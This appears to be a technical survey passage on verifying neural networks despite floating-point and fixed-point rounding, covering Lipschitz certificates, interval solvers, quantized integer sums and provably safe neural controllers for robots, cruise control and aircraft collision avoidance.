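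Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on networks they had manipulated to behave differently in different environments, some depending on the precision of the arithmetic and others on the order of the additions. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest of the ordering tests. One network classified 98.11% of the test inputs correctly at one precision and only 0.11% at another. The second figure is far worse than guessing, so the network was systematically choosing wrong classes.

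Anyone who measured accuracy on the device itself would notice such a network immediately, but a certification body that runs its tests and verifier on a different machine might not. The experiment proves that none of the ten configurations is practically sound, though it does not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

### Bounds for a known order

If the device's order of operations and precision are known, a verifier can compute every interval in the same order and format, rounding outward. If two intervals contain the device's values for two terms, the interval for their sum contains the device's rounded sum, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Repeating this argument for each operation gives bounds on the device's actual output.

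A developer who controls the whole program can use this method. Software verifiers for C do something similar when they take the order of operations from the code, and they also capture effects such as the drop in SoftSign that Manino and colleagues found. On other systems, a library may switch to a different algorithm, or a parallel processor may add whichever numbers are ready first, so a proof for one order covers only some runs. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest stating which implementations a sound verifier's results apply to.

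There is also a bound that covers every order at once. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. If underflow and overflow play no part, the computed value of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ differs from the exact value by at most

γₙ(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

For the terms 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, this gives an error of at most about 6. The resulting interval, from about −5 to 7, contains the results of all possible orders of addition. It is wide because the bound does not account for the large terms cancelling.

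It is less clear whether such bounds remain useful after many layers. *TAO* (2025), which compares network computations across devices, bounds the rounding error of each operation separately, on the grounds that carrying the bounds from one operation to the next is impractical for deep models.

### Lipschitz certificates under rounding

For networks of moderate depth, this judgement now looks too pessimistic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) carries rounding bounds through networks with up to twelve hidden layers. It starts from a method that uses a Lipschitz constant L for the margin. If the margin at x is m(x) and the input can move a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the idealized network is robust whenever m(x) > Lε. This check takes milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues had already built a formally verified version that calculates with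 exact fractions.

The constant L usually overestimates how quickly the margin can fall, but this slack does not always cover the rounding errors. Murray tested three image classifiers and found counterexamples to the verified certifier's guarantees in every format tried. The search stopped after 30 counterexamples for each combination of classifier and format. The last column of the table gives γₙ for a neuron with 784 inputs.

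| Format | Allowed distance in the counterexamples | γ₇₈₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ | 0.47 |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The distances are much smaller than the standard values for these classifiers, which range from 0.141 to 0.3. At 16 bits, however, the largest distance is only about 16 times smaller than the lowest standard value.

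Murray also ran a more realistic search, using the standard distances, unaltered test images and variations with 8-bit pixels. It found no counterexample for the three honestly trained 32-bit networks. This suggests that rounding rarely matters for such networks in practice, though it does not prove that no counterexample exists.

The result was different when Murray changed the three networks' weights so that the exact calculation stayed nearly the same while the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an 8-bit image within the allowed distance that the network classified differently. It also refuted 204 of the certificates issued for the clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) of those for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Restricting inputs to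 8-bit images therefore does not protect against someone who chooses the weights.

A larger L would not help, because a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the idealized network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m̂ be the margin of the deployed network. Let E₁ bound the difference between m̂ and m at the sample x, and let E₂ bound it at every allowed input. For any allowed input x′,

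m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

If m̂(x) exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂, the last expression is positive, and the deployed network assigns the same class to every input in the region. For example, with L = 1, ε = 0.3, E₁ = 0.02 and E₂ = 0.03, the margin must exceed 0.35 instead of 0.30.

The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. If the error in a layer's inputs is at most D, the error in its outputs is at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the greatest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen a vector. The term β covers the new rounding errors and grows with the size of the values. With α = 2, β = 0.001 and no error in the network's input, the bounds after the first, second and third layers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.007. The method also checks at each layer that no allowed input can cause an overflow, because the error formulas don't apply if one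 occurs.

These bounds assume the worst case at every layer. Before deployment, a developer can tighten them by running the network on the sample in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The measurement only helps find the exact margin, so the guarantee still holds on machines that add numbers in a different order.

The table compares the method with GPUPoly, which applies DeepPoly's linear bounds on a GPU. The table lists verifiable accuracy in percent, first for the idealized network and then for the 32-bit one. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, used here in its 62-class version.

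| Dataset | Murray, idealized | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, idealized | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |

The comparison favors GPUPoly because its allowed region lies inside Murray's, which makes its task easier, and because the last column comes from a modified version that undercounts 32-bit rounding errors. The unmodified 32-bit version proved almost nothing on three of these four datasets. Murray attributes the difference to how errors accumulate. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances grow with the network's width and depth.

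CIFAR-10 is the exception among the datasets. Its images have 3,072 pixel values, which makes the input vectors long compared with the small allowed distance, and rounding errors grow with vector length. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses very little.

The method certifies nothing at 16 bits because, by the bound γ₇₈₄, a single sum can be off by up to 47% of the total size of its terms. For the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, the figure is about 350%. GPUPoly's 16-bit version also proves nothing. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error considerably. Murray leaves a bound for this kind of arithmetic to future work.

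The certificates also depend on the machine rounding each operation in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow's 32-bit arithmetic replaced extremely small results with zero, contrary to the default rules. An extended version of the theory allows for this with little loss, but it does not cover fused operations or special hardware. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the main theory but not the Python program that applies it. The experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, so other networks may lose more.

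### Interval and integer-program methods

Other recent work deals mainly with rounding in the verifier. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver that uses outward rounding on CPUs and graphics processors. JET represents every neuron by an interval and narrows these intervals in both directions. For the constraint x = y + z, it uses the intervals for y and z to narrow the one for x, and then uses those for x and z to narrow the one for y. If no contradiction appears, JET tests the midpoint of the input region as a possible counterexample, splits the region in two and continues. It handles a ReLU as a maximum, without the binary variables of an integer program.

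Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the networks that encode SAT formulas, whose correct verdicts are known. They switched off the heuristic searches for counterexamples that some tools run first, and allowed five minutes per problem.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
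| PyRAT, CPU with sound rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Each wrong verdict was a claim that no counterexample existed. Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point errors, but the test does not distinguish these from ordinary programming errors. With its usual settings, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition.

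JET made no mistakes either, but its only two verdicts were counterexamples, which anyone can confirm by running the network. It completed no proofs, so the experiment gives no evidence that its main advantage is useful in practice. Its proofs would also apply to the idealized network, because its intervals enclose exact results rather than those of a particular device.

Tsao and Talbot also show that Gurobi's solution to a system of six equations with sines and cosines lies slightly outside the intervals computed by an outward-rounding solver. The discrepancies are around 10⁻¹⁴, far below the tolerances that solvers like Gurobi normally allow. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but it is much weaker evidence that Gurobi would give a false proof than the results of Zombori and colleagues.

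Integer programs can also allow for rounding on the device by constraining each computed value to a small interval instead of using an exact equation. According to Murray, the 2024 method FMIPVerify does this, but its tests used MNIST and clothing images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about ten times smaller than Murray's.

### When integer sums depend on order

Integer arithmetic avoids most of these problems. Sums that wrap around on overflow give the same result in any order, because they are computed modulo a fixed power of two. Sums that saturate can still depend on the order of addition.

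| Order | Wrapping | Saturating |
|---|---|---|
| (7 + 1) − 1 | −8 − 1 = 7 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| 7 + (1 − 1) | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

With wrapping, an overflow partway through the sum does not change the result as long as the final sum fits into the word. With saturation, the result can depend on the order of addition unless the word can hold every partial sum, which is guaranteed if it can hold the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the MNIST layer with 784 pixels and 8-bit weights, that sum is at most 25,589,760, so a 32-bit register is safe under either rule.

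The same layer can produce rounding errors on a device that stores its integers as 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format represents every whole number only up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), so it might round larger sums. Jia and Rinard describe a way to remove these errors. If all neuron values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. The device can then round each computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁, which gives the exact result if the error is less than half of s₀s₁. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, s₀s₁ is 1/256, so the method corrects any error below 1/512.

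Some quantized networks also use floating-point numbers between layers. PyTorch's scheme multiplies each integer sum by a real scale factor before rounding. This floating-point step is a single multiplication, so summation order doesn't matter, but its precision can still affect which way a value rounds. The formula has to reproduce this step exactly.

An attacker can hide unwanted behaviour in an integer network too, but the formula now includes any behaviour triggered by the number format or the order of wrapping sums. The verifier's own arithmetic remains a possible weakness, for example when Gurobi solves the exact encoding of Mistry and colleagues. A SAT solver avoids this risk because it works only with true and false values.

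## Controllers that must keep a vehicle safe indefinitely

An exact formula for a network is not enough to prove that the car it drives is safe. The controller runs on a chip with finitely many states, but the car's position and speed are real numbers that keep changing between control decisions. The car also has to avoid a crash however long the trip lasts, and an acceleration that looks harmless now can make a collision unavoidable ten seconds later.

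*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) handles the physics and the network in separate proofs. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each situation. An engineer first proves that any controller following this rule keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely. This proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. A network verifier then proves that the network always follows the rule.

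The second proof applies to the idealized network. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the method to controllers that run in fixed-point arithmetic.

### A robot in front of a wall

Their running example is a robot at distance p from a wall. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses a velocity v towards the wall. Suppose first that the robot cannot reverse, so v is at least 0. The envelope allows any such v with

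p − Tv ≥ 0.

This rule is safe in real arithmetic. Between two decisions the distance shrinks steadily from p to at least p − Tv, so if both values are non-negative, every distance in between is too. The condition p ≥ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant, like those used for circuits, except that each step now includes continuous motion.

An arbitrarily small error in v breaks the rule. At p = 0 the only allowed velocity is 0, and if the motor turns this into 0.01, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't prevent the collision. Suppose T is one second, the velocity can be off by up to 0.01 metres per second, and the robot stops half a metre from the wall. It may then creep forward by a centimetre per period. Since it cannot move back, it can reach the wall after 50 periods and hit it in the next one.

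If the robot can reverse, the controller can correct such errors. For errors of up to δ, it needs to choose a v with

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

At the wall, this means backing away at a speed of at least δ.

The paper's example controller is v = M − 100/(p + 10), where M is a constant. The table shows the distance from the wall after one second. In the columns with errors, the sensor reads 0.25 too high and the robot moves 0.25 faster than the controller's output.

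| Distance p | M = 10, no errors | M = 10, with errors | M = 9.5, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.494 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.361 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.307 | 1.807 |

With M = 10, the controller is safe in real arithmetic but can hit the wall when there are errors. With M = 9.5, Teuber and colleagues proved it safe for all distances up to 100 and all sensor and velocity errors up to 0.25. The first row shows that hardly any room is left.

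### A game between the controller and the errors

Before checking a network, an engineer needs to know whether the envelope can tolerate errors at all. Teuber and colleagues express this question as a game between Demon and Angel. Demon chooses the control actions and wins if the vehicle stays safe forever. Angel chooses the errors and everything else the model leaves open, such as the exact time of the next decision. The names seem reversed because the underlying logic gives a program's open choices to Angel. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win using only actions that the envelope allows.

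This game has no time limit, but the invariant reduces it to a single round. Let x₀ be the true state, x₁ the state as the sensor reports it, x₂ the chosen action and x₃ the action that the vehicle carries out. The envelope is robust if, for every x₀ in the invariant and every possible x₁, there is an x₂ such that

- the envelope allows x₂ in the reported state x₁, and
- the envelope allows every x₃ that an error can produce from x₂ in the true state x₀.

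The vehicle then always carries out an allowed action, so the original safety proof still applies and the next round starts inside the invariant again.

For the robot that can reverse, let V be its top speed in either direction, and suppose that only the velocity can be off. Then for every p ≥ 0 there must be a v with

−V + δ ≤ v ≤ V − δ and v ≤ p/T − δ.

Such a v exists if the lower limit is no greater than either upper limit. The tightest case is p = 0, where −V + δ ≤ −δ gives δ ≤ V/2. An error can shift the robot's next position by Tδ in either direction, so if there is a second wall at distance W from the first, 2Tδ must not exceed W.

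The one-round condition is sufficient but not necessary. If it fails in a state the vehicle never reaches, the envelope may still be robust, and a stronger invariant that excludes this state could prove it.

The game also assumes worse errors than rounding usually causes. A fixed-point controller can represent the velocity 0 exactly, so rounding alone need not make a stopped robot creep forward. Angel, however, may choose the worst error in every period. The analysis therefore also covers a faulty motor, but it can reject a controller that would have been safe on the actual chip.

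### From the envelope to fixed-point code

A network doesn't get to choose among several good actions, because each input gives it one output. The condition for a network f therefore replaces "there is an x₂" with the action that f computes. For the robot it requires

p − T(f(p + e) + ε) ≥ 0

for every p ≥ 0, every sensor error e of at most δₚ and every velocity error ε of at most δᵥ, in addition to the speed limits. This is a property of the idealized network with two extra inputs, e and ε, so existing verifiers for real arithmetic can check it.

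The last step is to produce code whose error stays below δᵥ. Teuber and colleagues use Daisy, a tool that bounds the rounding error of fixed-point programs with interval or affine arithmetic. Daisy lengthens all words equally until the bound is small enough, then shortens individual variables where the bound permits. For the robot's formula, 32-bit words give an error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, far less than the 0.25 the proof allows. Mixed word lengths of at most 17 bits are enough and reduce the latency on the target FPGA from 68 clock cycles to 30.

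The bound δᵥ plays the same role as d does in the score rule, but here the network's answer may change as long as every possible answer is safe.

The budget δᵥ has to cover the motor's inaccuracy as well as rounding. If the motor can be off by 0.10, only 0.15 remains for rounding. Teuber and colleagues let Daisy use the whole budget in their examples, so any motor error would have to fit within whatever Daisy leaves unused.

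### Which steps a computer can decide

No algorithm can decide, for every system that combines programs and differential equations, whether it can reach an unsafe state. An engineer therefore has to either supply the envelope and the invariant and guide the proof in KeYmaera X, or reuse a proven envelope from earlier work. But *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) gives an algorithm for safety over a limited time when the differential equations are polynomial. Given an error size, it either proves that the system is robustly safe or correctly reports that it isn't robustly safe against errors of that size.

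The two remaining conditions, one for the envelope and one for the network, involve no motion. If the errors come from short programs without loops and the envelope is polynomial, these conditions contain only addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for every" and "there is". Quantifier elimination can decide any such formula over the real numbers. It replaces a statement such as "there is a v between these limits" with a comparison of the limits, as in the calculation for V/2. These formulas can express ReLU networks but not networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

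Quantifier elimination can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables, so it is impractical for a formula that includes every neuron. The tool N³V, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built for VerSAILLE, approximates the polynomial constraints with linear ones and passes them to nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks. When nnenum finds a region with a possible counterexample, the network is linear on that region, so the solver Z3 can check the original constraints there with only the network's inputs as variables. In the 2024 aircraft study, one proof succeeded only because of this second check.

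Bounding the rounding error is also automatic, but Daisy's bound is not tight and its search for short words is heuristic, so it may choose longer words than necessary.

### Two cruise controls and two aircraft networks

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to four networks. Two of them control a car that follows another car. One outputs any acceleration within a range, and the other selects full braking, no acceleration or full acceleration. Both networks have 256 ReLU neurons and about 12,000 parameters. The other two have 270 ReLU neurons each and belong to a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches.

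| Network | Error bound | Check without errors | Check with errors | Uniform word length | Latency in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 32 bits | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 bits | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 42 bits | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 42 bits | 656 |

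The latencies are for versions with mixed word lengths. They come from the compiler for the FPGA and not from measurements on a chip.

**Continuous cruise control.** The envelope from 2024 turned out not to be robust. It lets the car approach as long as braking at full strength would still prevent a crash, so it guarantees safety only if the brakes deliver that strength. For example, a car that closes in at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but 50 metres if an error weakens the braking to 4. If it starts to brake at 45 metres, the error makes it crash. Unlike the robot that cannot reverse, the car can avoid this by braking earlier, because weakened brakes still slow it down. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to account for inexact braking, proved it safe and robust, and verified the existing network against it.

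This network is a classifier that chooses among three actions, so near a boundary between two of them any rounding error can change its choice. Its margin cannot exceed 2d at every input. Wherever an error could change the choice, every action that might result must be safe. This check succeeded for errors of up to 0.01, so the envelope is also robust to such errors.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system uses a different network depending on the advice it last gave. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer analysed eight of these networks in real arithmetic, for intruders in level flight. They proved only two safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each of the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one case, the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

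The 2025 results extend the two successful proofs to fixed-point versions of the networks, with an error bound printed as 25⁻³, or 0.000064. The advisory system as a whole is still not safe, because new advice can switch control to one of the six unsafe networks. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead. Their conclusion is fair for three of the networks, but the check for the continuous cruise control took more than four times as long. Daisy needed another 1.5 to 2 hours per network.

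Mixed word lengths saved only 2% to 6% of the bits and at most 0.7% of the latency. The words are also surprisingly long compared with the 6 to 10 bits used in the digit classifiers of Giacobbe and colleagues. Daisy has to prove a worst-case bound on the distance from an idealized network, which those classifiers did not need. The aircraft networks end up with longer words than 32-bit floating point. The main benefit of the fixed-point code is therefore its proven error bound, although even 656 cycles would take less than 7 microseconds at 100 megahertz.

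### What the proofs take for granted

The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies only to a model of the world. In the cruise control model, the front car drives at constant speed forever, so the proof does not apply if that car brakes. In the robot's model, the robot can change speed instantly. In every model, the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds.

The error bounds are assumptions too, so a proof for sensor errors of up to 0.25 does not cover a dirty sensor that is off by 0.30. Only the robot example includes a sensor error. In the continuous cruise control, the error term affects only the network's output, so the proof assumes the car measures distance and speed exactly. The aircraft study uses a similar term.

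The proofs also depend on several programs being correct. KeYmaera X uses Mathematica for quantifier elimination, and N³V relies on nnenum, whose floating-point calculations could in principle cause a false proof. Daisy cannot handle loops or arrays, so Teuber and colleagues unroll each network before the analysis and put the loops back afterwards. An error in this conversion, in Daisy or in the compiler could produce a circuit that exceeds the bound.

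Another weak point was that VerSAILLE combined the two proofs with pen and paper, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. Their framework, Vehicle, lets a developer write the network's specification once, then translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and an assumption for a theorem prover. This removes the risk that the two proofs use different specifications.

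One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the car must never leave the road. The proof, which they completed in four theorem provers, requires the network f to satisfy

|f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous one x₁ are at most 3.25 in absolute value. This model moves in discrete steps, but a second example, a drug dosing device, has continuous dynamics.

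The proofs in the theorem provers still depend on Marabou's result being correct, and that result applies to the idealized network. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import checkable certificates, such as those that Desmartin and colleagues verify in Imandra. The crosswind example could easily account for rounding. If the outputs of a fixed-point version differ from those of the idealized network by at most d, verifying the idealized network with a bound of 1.25 − d instead of 1.25 is enough.

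*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) addresses the step from the model to the program. It combines a logic for Java programs with one for continuous motion, and uses the combined logic to prove that a car with a Java controller never overshoots a stop sign.

### Safe for five seconds or for ever

Most verification tools for vehicles with neural controllers compute which states the vehicle can reach within a limited time. They start from a set of states, enclose every state the vehicle can reach in one step, and repeat from that enclosure. This method needs no envelope or hand-made invariant, but the enclosures tend to grow with every step.

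*Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (T S, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) added rounding to this approach. Its tool, Nexus, widens the network's output by a fixed error at each step and then generates fixed-point code that stays within this error. For an inverted pendulum on a cart, Nexus proved that the pendulum stays balanced for one second, or 20 control steps, with errors of up to 10⁻⁵. With this error, it proved 8 of 12 benchmarks safe and generated code for 7 of them. With an error of 10⁻³, it proved 7 safe and generated code for 5. No successful run took much longer than a minute, whereas Daisy needed hours, but most of the networks Nexus checked were much smaller.

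The time limits are still short. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's comparison of four such tools. In the cruise control benchmark, the front car suddenly brakes, and the tools check the next five seconds for starting gaps of 79 to 100 metres. CORA proved the controller safe for those five seconds in about three seconds of computation. In another benchmark, a docking spacecraft has to respect a speed limit for 40 seconds. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states grew too large to show whether the spacecraft always stays within the limit. The five-second cruise control proof covers braking by the front car, which the proof for unlimited time does not.

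Such tools can sometimes prove safety over an infinite horizon, although *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, calls them fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their approximation errors compound. If the states reachable after one more step all lie within the previous step's set, no later step can leave that set, so it is an invariant. For example, if the enclosure covers gaps of 5 to 100 metres after 60 steps and gaps of 5 to 99 metres after 61, with the speeds nested in the same way, every later gap also lies between 5 and 100 metres.

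*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) obtains guarantees with no time limit in this way. Its controllers are Boolean circuits made of small lookup tables. Each circuit compares measurements with fixed thresholds, which divide the possible states into finitely many cells, and assigns one exact action to each cell. The controller therefore needs no error bound, and only the physics must be over-approximated.

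When the analysis finds a possible collision, ReachECO searches for earlier actions that would avoid it and changes the affected cells. It repaired all five cruise controllers tested and proved them safe indefinitely, again assuming that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The proofs cover about 96% of the states in which the car is approaching from less than 100 metres away and can still avoid a crash. When ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, repair and proof took 19 seconds on average and added 211 lookup tables to the circuit. The repairs raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

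These controllers avoid the long words and the hours of tuning, but so far Kresse and colleagues have tested the method only on systems with few state variables. Their safety definition also assumes exact measurements, but a small sensor error near a threshold can select the neighbouring cell. A proof that allows for such errors would have to check both cells' actions.
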